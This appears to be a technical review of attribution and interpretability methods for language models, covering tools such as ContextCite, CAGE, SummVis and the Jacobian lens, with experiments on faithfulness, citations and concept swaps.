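Sequence Salience doesn't include integrated gradients, although developers can add them. Its map of this review would leave both words blank, as it would if the model had ignored them. The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial on classifiers, warns that there is no simple way to tell these cases apart. The tutorial also includes an example sentence for which gradient-times-input gives scores with the opposite sign to those from the other methods.

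Like deletion, integrated gradients can't reveal which steps a network took. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, however they compute it.

### CafGa and the choice of unit

Sequence Salience shades a sentence according to the sum of its tokens' scores. Thirty tokens scoring 0.01 each therefore count for more than a single word scoring 0.2. Gradient-times-input scores can also be negative, so 0.4 and −0.4 cancel. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look too important, but they found no serious problem when they tried the tool informally.

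*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users divide the text into segments themselves. The tool deletes random combinations of segments, collects ten responses to each shortened text, and records how often the responses meet a condition, such as containing "no". A method called KernelSHAP then fits a weighted sum of the segments to these results, giving each segment a score as a whole. The tool doesn't need access to the model's internals.

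The fitted weights estimate Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is the change in the output from adding that segment, averaged over all the orders in which the segments could be added. In the toy model, whichever word comes first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients give the same result here, but not always. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁, which is the smaller value along the whole path, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

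In CafGa's example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. When whole sentences are scored, the two relevant ones score highest, but the user can't tell whether the answer depended on tartare being the only dish. The user then separates phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest of their 23-word sentence, and these phrases also score high. CafGa's fidelity score, which measures how quickly the answer changes when the highest-scoring segments are removed, rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

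Some of that rise comes from how CafGa measures fidelity. It counts the percentage of words removed, so deleting a decisive four-word phrase looks more efficient than deleting the whole sentence that contains it. The finer map locates the important words more precisely. The user concludes that the model followed the correct reasoning, but the scores show only that the answer depends on these phrases.

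Boyle and colleagues also asked four people who work with AI to compare explanations that other participants had made in CafGa with those of two automatic methods. The four found the participants' explanations most helpful 64 per cent of the time, against 28 and 8 per cent for the automatic ones. Readers may prefer segments that match how they would divide the text, so this result is about usefulness and plausibility.

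### LLM Analyzer: exploring the edits

A score for a single segment cannot show how segments combine, so LLM Analyzer lets users explore the edited texts behind the scores. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which is built around a table with one edited text per row. The columns show which segments the text contains and how often the model's response met the user's condition over five attempts. KernelSHAP scores still appear at the top, but users can also group the rows by any segments they choose. For the toy model, grouping by "dull" and "tedious" would show that either word is enough, which no pair of scores can express.

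The program analyses each sentence's grammar before cutting it. If it deletes "in", for example, it also deletes "the neck". In tests on 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, education and news, a grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2 per cent of the shortened versions. The shortened sentences are therefore less unusual as input to a language model than sentences with random gaps, though grammatical text can still be unlikely.

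Users can also replace segments. Cheng and colleagues imagine a trainee doctor testing GPT-3.5 on a question about a woman with a urinary infection who is 22 weeks pregnant. The model correctly chooses the drug nitrofurantoin. The trainee groups the edited texts that mention both the pregnancy stage and the burning pain. The model usually chooses the drug for these texts, but for 20 of them it does so less than half the time. When the trainee changes "22 weeks" to "38 weeks", when the drug is unsuitable, the model usually but not always stops choosing it. A highlight on "at 22 weeks gestation" would have shown that the phrase mattered, but not that the model sometimes makes the wrong choice at 38 weeks.

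Eight people tried the tool. They rated it 4.62 out of 5 for exploring what would happen if the text changed, but 3.75 for explaining why the model gave its answer. Two had trouble interpreting the Shapley scores. Each row records what the model did with that text, so users need to trust an approximation only when they generalise to texts they haven't tried.

### Deletion curves and unfamiliar text

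Researchers often test highlights with a deletion curve. They rank the words by score, remove the highest-ranked few, record the model's output, and repeat until nothing is left. If the highlights are faithful, the output should change early. An insertion curve starts with no text and adds the highest-ranked words first, so faithful highlights should restore the original answer early. The area under each curve summarizes it as a single number.

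The output may also change because the shortened text is unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for images in 2017, and said they could think of no test that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or a damaged input. If a ranking happens to start with the words that hold the sentences together, deleting them may change the output at once and make the ranking look faithful. Another weakness, which Boyle and colleagues point out, is that tools like CafGa calculate their scores from deletions and then check them with more deletions.

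Deletion and insertion tests can give opposite results for the same highlights. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) removed words from long film reviews in steps of 5 per cent and recorded how often Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer. On deletion, where higher is better, plain gradients scored 0.168, slightly worse than the 0.177 for random scores. On insertion, where lower is better, they scored 0.136, better than the 0.172 for random scores. On yes/no questions about a passage, plain gradients also beat random scores on deletion, with 0.296 against 0.229.

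### Comparing methods on equal amounts of text

Huang and Chan's main experiment corrects an earlier test that treats scores as probabilities. That test keeps each word's input numbers with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise replaces them with zeros. It then measures *D*, the distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the full text and on the altered text. With *D*₀ as the distance when every input is zero, the two measures are

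sufficiency = max(0, *D₀* − *D*(high-scoring words kept)) / *D₀*

comprehensiveness = *D*(high-scoring words removed) / *D₀*

Unlike in *ERASER*, high values are good for both measures. But methods that give words higher scores on average keep more of them, which raises sufficiency. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while the gradient methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores therefore got 0.132 for sufficiency, compared with 0.087 for plain gradients. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own.

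Huang and Chan solve this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen to give the average they want. Squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, gives 0.64 and 0.04, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.34 without changing the order. They tested every method at 19 averages from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples each, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. The texts came from two sets of film reviews, one set of yes/no questions and two writing tasks. The table shows each method's results averaged over all five. It includes their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with information from attention.

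| Scores | Llama 8B: sufficiency | Llama 8B: compr. | Mistral 7B: sufficiency | Mistral 7B: compr. | Llama 70B: sufficiency | Llama 70B: compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
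| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

All the methods beat random scores on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, the three gradient methods clearly beat random scores only with the smaller Llama, and even there they fell slightly below random on both sets of film reviews. Grad-ELLM had the best comprehensiveness throughout, but Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each model and dataset by comparing results on these same measures, which favours it.

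The averages hide the fact that the methods did better than random only when the target average was above about 0.5. This is a more serious problem for highlighting tools, because users of a heat map look mainly at the few darkest words, where the evidence is weakest. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need a lot of context or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Even after the correction, a sentence with some of its inputs set to zero is unlike ordinary text.

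### Prompt words and the model's own words

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things: the number to explain (such as a logit or a probability), what to hold fixed, which part of the output to explain, how the model generates text, and which parts of the text can receive credit.

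Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If a salience map can credit every earlier token for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If it can credit only the prompt, the credit goes mainly to "black". Both maps can be correct, but they measure different things. Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to treat the first kind of map as an account of the prompt's role.

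In Nguyen's example, a model's summary of an article contains a false statement. The map shades the summary's preceding words but barely shades the article, so the user concludes that the article didn't lead to the false statement. But the map covers only the prediction of one token, after the model had already written the words before it. Users of Sequence Salience can easily make this mistake because it shades the prompt and the earlier output together. To find which part of the article led to the false statement, they need scores for the article alone, such as those ContextCite provides.

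Nguyen measured the effect by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B's short answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the total score, the question 25 per cent, the general instructions 10 per cent, and formatting tokens 36 per cent, much of it on the opening marker that also attracts attention. Excluding the model's own words changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, with a correlation of 0.63 between the old and new rankings. Explaining the output token's probability instead of its logit changed the ranking about as much (0.62), although both describe the same prediction.

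Completeness also failed in this model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. As the input moves from the baseline to the real text, the choice of sub-networks can change abruptly, which gradients don't capture. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47 per cent of that change. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the gap to 17 per cent.

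Even so, deleting tokens in order of their scores worked better than deleting them in random order for 91 per cent of the output tokens, and inserting them by score worked better for 78 per cent. These results look much better than Huang and Chan's, but the deletions could include the answer's own earlier words, which often strongly affect the next one.

### CAGE: following influence through earlier output

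A salience map that attributes the output only to the prompt omits any influence the prompt had through text the model wrote before its answer. In the restaurant example with written principles, Gemma's recommendation depended strongly on the analysis it had just written, and that analysis depended on the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that restores this indirect influence. Their "attribution graph" connects pieces of text, whereas the graphs in Circuit Tracer connect features inside the model. CAGE starts with any scoring method and applies it to each piece of output in turn, with all the earlier text eligible for credit. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these shares, the total influence is

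*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. *A* contains the direct influence, *A*² the influence through one intermediate piece, and so on. Suppose that the recommendation takes 0.4 of its influence from a principle in the prompt and 0.6 from the model's analysis, which in turn takes 0.2 from the principle and 0.8 from the name of the dish. The principle's total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and the dish, which had no direct influence at all, gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

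Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the prompt's direct scores, using five scoring methods and four Llama and Qwen models. For maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40 per cent and a maximum of 134 per cent.

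The paper's abstract describes the 40 per cent as a gain in faithfulness, but this test is closer to measuring plausibility, because it compares the scores with the sentences a person would need to solve the problem. The deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, though its average gains were smaller, at 11 per cent on question answering and fact listing and 16 per cent on maths. These tests replace whole sentences with end-of-text markers, which may also disrupt the models' behaviour, but the deletions are the same for both methods.

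Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not as a direct account of the computation. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which removes any sentence that made the output less likely. The rescaling is also a strong assumption because it divides all the credit for each piece of output among the earlier pieces of text. Even when a model writes a fact it learned in training, CAGE gives the prompt full credit for it.

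## SummVis and ContextCite: linking a summary to its source

People who check a summary usually want to know which sentences of the article it came from. Corroborative attribution means looking for article sentences that support the summary, while contributive attribution means looking for the ones that caused the model to write it. The results can differ. If a model misreads a sentence about a lawsuit, nothing in the article supports the mistaken summary, but the misread sentence still caused it.

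### SummVis: links by resemblance

*SummVis* (Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source tool that displays an article beside one or more summaries of it. Coloured underlines connect runs of words that appear in both texts. Summary words missing from the article are in bold, and missing names are in red. A dotted underline marks a summary word that is close in meaning to some word in the article. Hovering over the word shows the closest matches, and clicking it scrolls the article to the best one.

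To compare meanings, SummVis represents each word as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, *u* and *v*:

similarity = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The lists come from a separate language model, RoBERTa, or from a fixed table with one list for each word. SummVis doesn't use the internals of the model that wrote the summary, and it links summaries written by people in the same way. A link therefore shows that two passages are alike, which is at best indirect evidence that the model used one to write the other.

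Resemblance is still useful for finding errors. In Vig and colleagues' main example, four models summarised a first-person article, and three of the summaries named a person the article never mentions. The human-written reference summary also contained a name that wasn't in the article. Vig and colleagues suggest that the models learned to add names from references like this one, but they didn't test this.

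The similarity scores were less helpful. When Vig and colleagues compared the models' summaries with the reference, the invented name "David" scored higher (0.28) than the correct word "man" (0.21). The closest match for both was "Timothy", which probably resembles another name more than it resembles "man".

Newer tools replace word similarity with natural language inference, in which a separate model judges whether one text implies another. *Where did you get that?* (2025) uses this to match summary sentences with article sentences. It also reports that SummaC, an automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its source, consistently gave higher scores to summaries that copy the article's wording than to those that paraphrase it. Even a perfect inference judgement would show only that the article supports the summary.

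### ContextCite: removing sentences and fitting a formula

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the model's use of the article, by removing parts of it and recalculating how probable the original summary is. For each recalculation, the model computes the probability it would have given each token of that summary, without writing a new one.

Suppose that an article has three sentences, and the natural logarithm of the summary's probability changes as follows.

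| Article given to the model | Log-probability of the summary | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | −2 | – |
| Without the first | −10 | 8 |
| Without the second | −2 | 0 |
| Without the third | −3 | 1 |

A drop of 8 means the summary is about 3,000 times less probable, and a drop of 1 means it is about 2.7 times less probable. The summary therefore depends heavily on the first sentence and slightly on the third, while removing the second makes no difference.

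Removing one sentence at a time takes as many runs as there are sentences, and it never shows what happens when two are missing together. Like CafGa, ContextCite removes random sets instead and fits a weighted sum to the results. Each sentence has an even chance of staying, and the formula is:

*ŷ* = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weights *w*ᵢ are the attribution scores. The quantity *ŷ* estimates the logit of the summary's probability *p*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is close to the log-probability when *p* is small. On this scale, the drops in the example are 8.1, 0 and 1.1. If the effects are additive, the fitted weights will be close to these numbers.

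The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits summaries because a typical statement depends on only a few source sentences. It also means that ContextCite needs few runs, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 for a text of 98 sentences. To explain a single sentence of the summary, they use its probability given the article and the preceding part of the summary. They reuse the same 32 runs for every summary sentence.

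### When the article repeats a fact

Now suppose the second sentence repeats the fact in the first. The log-probability stays at −2 if either sentence is present and falls to −10 if both are missing. Removing one sentence at a time gives each a score of 0, as it did for "dull" and "tedious" in the toy model.

Random removal does better because some runs lack both sentences. When the first sentence is present, the log-probability is always −2. When it is missing, the average is −6, halfway between −2 and −10. The best-fitting weight for the first sentence is the difference, 4, and the second sentence also gets 4. (LASSO's penalty would reduce both a little.) These weights correctly predict a drop of 8 when both sentences are missing, but they also predict a drop of 4 when only one is missing, and the real drop is 0.

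More copies of a fact make the scores misleading. If five sentences state the same fact, each gets a weight of 8/2⁴ = 0.5. That is lower than the score of 1 for the minor third sentence in the original example, even though the summary depends far more on the repeated fact. On average, all five are missing in only one run out of 32, so the fitted weights may not reflect the fact at all.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the formula to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest checking its predictions on a few random removals held back for testing. One of their examples, a report on a gambling company, contains this kind of repetition. For a summary of the report, the sentence about a director's arrest at Heathrow airport scored highest, at 34.3. Two other sentences that report a director's arrest over a £21 million fraud scored 19.1 and 10.8.

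Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. ContextCite also misses the indirect influence that CAGE was designed to restore. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may not credit the article's mention of 1990 for the age.

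### Tests on news summaries

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which averaged 32 sentences. They asked models to summarise each in up to three sentences. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in log-probability. Another removed new random sets of sentences and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects, where 1 is perfect agreement.

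With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on both tests for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. The alternatives were attention weights, gradients, removing one sentence at a time, and similarity of meaning. The similarity method ranks article sentences by how closely they resemble the summary sentence, much as SummVis does for words. That method's weaker results are fairly direct evidence that resemblance is a poorer guide than ContextCite to what a model used.

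In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) repeated the tests on the same collection of news articles. ContextCite's rank correlation was 0.94 on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.85 on Qwen3 32B. But on both Qwen models, another method, AttriBoT, was better at finding the single most important sentence. On Qwen3 8B, removing AttriBoT's top choice lowered the log-probability about twice as much as removing ContextCite's. As with CafGa's tests, each test favours the method that deletes text in the same way the test does. The rank correlation test deletes random sets of sentences, as ContextCite does, and the top-sentence test deletes one sentence at a time, as AttriBoT does.

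Better evidence comes from cases where the cause is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a search program to find strings of characters that would make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise a Wikipedia article containing them. Of 1,000 attempts, 22 worked. ContextCite gave the inserted string the highest score in 85 per cent of these. In one of the misses, an article about a lake in New York State, the highest score went to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini turned out to refuse that article even without the inserted string, so ContextCite had probably identified the real cause. However, refusals are easier to trace than ordinary summaries because a single passage can trigger them.

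### A sentence-level method for closed models

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed text, which many commercial services do not provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes ESCI, which needs only the model's written answers. ESCI trains a small network on many prompts and answers to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. A second network learns to pick out the prompt sentences that the first one scores as most compatible with a chosen sentence of the answer. After about 20,000 queries to the model for training, ESCI can explain new answers without further queries.

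ESCI learns which prompt sentences tend to accompany which answers. Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational rather than causal, which makes it more like SummVis than ContextCite, although they can also train it on the model's answers to shortened prompts.

They tested whether its choices affect the output on a task similar to summarising, in which a model writes a biography from a list of facts. For sufficiency, they gave the model only the selected facts and had it write again. For comprehensiveness, they gave it everything except those facts. They then used a separate language-inference model to check whether the new text implied the original sentence. Both scores measure how much of the original sentence the new text still implies, so low comprehensiveness is good here, unlike in *ERASER*.

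| Method of selection | Llama 3.1 8B: sufficiency | Llama 3.1 8B: compr. | Gemma 2 9B: sufficiency | Gemma 2 9B: compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.800 | 0.572 |
| LIME, using only the text | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.839 | 0.589 |
| Matching words | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.782 | 0.602 |
| Random | 0.408 | 0.652 | 0.531 | 0.814 |

ESCI clearly beats random selection and slightly beats word matching. LIME has a larger gap between sufficiency and comprehensiveness on both models, but it needs up to 1,000 queries per prompt. The ranking changes when Rezaee and colleagues measure the probability of the original sentence instead. On Llama, the gap becomes 0.725 for word matching and 0.124 for ESCI. The models had instructions to use only the listed facts, so the biographies repeat much of their wording. Resemblance can be a good guide to which facts a model used when it copies, but summaries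 that paraphrase are harder to trace.

ESCI's comprehensiveness stays above 0.5 even with the selected facts removed. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to fill in plausible text from memory. Their measure may also contribute, because it ignores the verdict "neutral" and compares only "implied" with "contradicted". A new biography that leaves out a fact can therefore get a middling score.

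### When the model already knows the fact

Language models often don't need the supplied text to answer a question. In *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024) put 790 questions to GPT-4o without the Wikipedia passages that contained the answers. It failed on 311. For the other 479, removing the passage might have made little difference to the answer.

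A removal test can't remove knowledge stored in the model's weights, so that knowledge acts like another copy of the sentence. In the three-sentence example, removing the first sentence causes a drop of 8, but the drop could be 0 if the model had learned the same fact in training. Random removal, which helped with two sentences in the article, doesn't help here because the model keeps that knowledge in every run. A score of 0 could mean that the model ignored the sentence, or that it used the fact from the sentence but could have produced the same output without it.

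To test this, Trinh and colleagues added knowledge to three models by training them further on cybersecurity documents, then compared the attribution scores before and after. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training documents and three from documents the models had not been trained on. After training, scores from ContextCite and two other methods based on the answer's probability shifted downwards. Scores from a fourth method, which uses the model's internal activations, changed only slightly. The rankings changed considerably for all four methods, with agreement between the rankings before and after training ranging from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

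They also adapted the methods to label each passage as already known to the model or new to it. The best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is strong evidence that users can't take a low score to mean the model already knew the passage. It is weaker evidence about what the model used, because the correct labels are based only on which passages came from the training documents, and a model may fail to learn a passage it was trained on or know the content of one it wasn't.

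ContextCite estimates the effect of removing text, so if a passage's effect shrinks after the model has learned its content, its score should shrink too. Trinh and colleagues call the lower scores unfaithful because the passage still supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this behaviour unintuitive, which seems fairer. A low score doesn't show that the article fails to support the summary. Someone checking facts needs a test of support, such as natural language inference, and can use ContextCite to find where an unsupported claim came from.

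### Citations the model writes itself

Many AI systems print a citation after each sentence of an answer or summary. The model usually generates these citations like any other text, so each one is the model's own statement about its source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the sentence, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on what the model wrote.

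Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers first and then finds a document to cite in support. For example, a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" may write "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then search for a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, and it looks the same as one from a model that took the answer from the document.

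To look for it, they had Command R+, a model designed to cite documents, answer questions from five retrieved passages. They copied a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. Command R+ then cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases if the document was chosen at random, 57 per cent if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else. These figures became the standard evidence that citations are often unfaithful, but the experiment had no control run without an added phrase.

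Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by copying four words of an answer into another passage. In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

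The control matters most for passages that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because Qwen had cited them, so without the added words it cited them every time. With the added words, it cited them somewhere in the new answer less often, 79 to 90 per cent of the time. This makes the earlier 55 per cent hard to interpret.

For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, so any change comes from the added words. Citations moved to the altered passage in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9 per cent on web text. The missing control can't explain why these rates are so far below 57 per cent, but the model or the way of choosing the phrases may.

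Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None of them cited more faithfully by this measure, and one did slightly worse on web text. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. It also gave the agents fixed passages, whereas in training they had run their own searches.

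Khan and Bhuyan show that four words can redirect a citation. This is narrower than their claim that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The original citation to the article on Ledger may well have been faithful. As they acknowledge, the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that passage. Both experiments also used questions rather than summaries, and a model has to draw more of a summary's content from the text.

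Removing the cited passage would be a more direct test, but it fails when the model has already learned the fact in training. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that faithfulness can't be observed from inputs and outputs alone. To find the attention heads and MLP layers that influence citations, it uses activation patching, which replaces activations inside the model with those from another run. Changing these components can make the model add a missing citation. This is causal evidence about how the model produces the citation marker, but the cited fact may come from a different part of the computation.

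## The Jacobian lens: reading a model's intermediate states as words

Researchers use lens methods to study the steps between a model's input and its output, which deletion tests can't show. A lens converts the activation at one layer and one token position into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary. If someone asks a model, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", a lens may show "spider" at a middle layer, although that word is in neither the question nor the answer.

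### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A model normally compares only its last activation with the learned list of numbers for each token. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested doing the same with activations from earlier layers, and called this the logit lens. For an activation *h*,

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*))

Here *W*ᵤ is the table that holds the list for each token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

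The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) runs Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the logit lens gives ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that a word has the same direction in the activations at every layer. But the encoding can change from layer to layer, so the assumption is less reliable further from the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites findings that the lens's readouts favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

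The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first corrects the activation with a matrix *A* and a constant list *b*:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*Ah* + *b*))

Each layer has its own *A* and *b*, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output, which is a different task from describing the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a question whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken middle step is "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the model onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. In the early layers, *A* had almost no effect, and nearly all of the improvement over the logit lens came from *b*. Because *b* is the same for every text, that improvement did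 not come from the activation.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Instead of training a correction to match the output, they measure how later layers respond to small changes in the activation:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t′*) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*)

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*Jh*))

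*J* is a Jacobian matrix, a table of numbers. Each entry measures how much one number in the final activation changes when one number at the earlier layer changes slightly. *J* is averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, every position *t* in them, and every position *t′* from *t* onwards. The average includes later positions because a model may prepare a word well before writing it. Averaging over many texts is meant to isolate an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word from its effect in one particular text.

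A model with a two-word vocabulary shows the difference between the lenses. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and the output layer maps the direction (1, 0) to "cat" and (0, 1) to "dog". The later layers swap the two numbers without rescaling them, for simplicity. The activation at some middle layer is (1, 0).

| Lens | List compared with the vocabulary | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" |
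|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | *h* = (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Jacobian lens | *Jh* = (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The model will favour "dog", so the J-lens is right and the logit lens is wrong.

Now suppose the later layers swap the numbers in only 80 per cent of texts and leave them unchanged in the rest. The average gives *Jh* = (0.2, 0.8), so the J-lens still puts "dog" first, even for the one text in five where this activation leads to "cat". A J-lens readout therefore describes what an activation tends to lead to across ordinary texts. Users naturally read it as showing what the model is representing in the text on the screen, which needs a separate test. Like the gradients in Sequence Salience, the matrix also describes only the effects of small changes.

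The average may favour some kinds of content over others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in open models, the J-lens mostly picks out directions that grow stronger through the layers and stay active across neighbouring positions. A lasting topic should therefore be easier to see through the lens than a passing detail.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Neuronpedia has a public version of the J-lens, with ready-made matrices for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. When its developers asked a Qwen model the spider question, the model answered correctly without writing any reasoning, and "spiders" topped the readout. Gurnee and colleagues' viewer shows a grid with the top token for every position and layer. Users can pin a word to see how its rank changes through the model.

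On the Gemma prompt in *J-Space*, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed "spider". At layer 25 the readout changed to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The order is sensible, but anyone who already knows the answer will find such a list convincing.

Swapping one concept for another gives better evidence. At each layer, a token's direction is its row in the table *W*ᵤ*J*. In the two-word example, the direction for "dog" at the middle layer is (1, 0). The program measures how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves everything else unchanged. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model then finishes its computation. When Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5,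 the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Neuronpedia's developers found it easy to overdo swaps on smaller models, and had to select fewer layers to get the result they wanted. If a user tries different layers until "6" appears, the swap shows that the "ant" direction can produce that answer, but choosing layers this way weakens the evidence that the model had been using "spider".

### What the swaps show

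Gurnee and colleagues also took a fixed set of 50 questions, each with one unspoken middle step, and swapped that step for another chosen at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might already contain some of "eight", in which case swapping in "ant" would also swap in some of "six". To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's invitation, accepts this argument for Claude. But when the reviewer's team reproduced the main findings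 on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts.

The swaps also work on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 ended the next line with "the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" made the model write "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

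Calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 takes three steps, which give 21, 42 and 49. In the J-lens readout for Opus 4.5, all three numbers rise together at first. Then 21 ranks first about 71 per cent of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that replacing activations identified the same depths as causal. This matters because, as the reviewer points out, the replacement tests used directions that didn't come from the J-lens.

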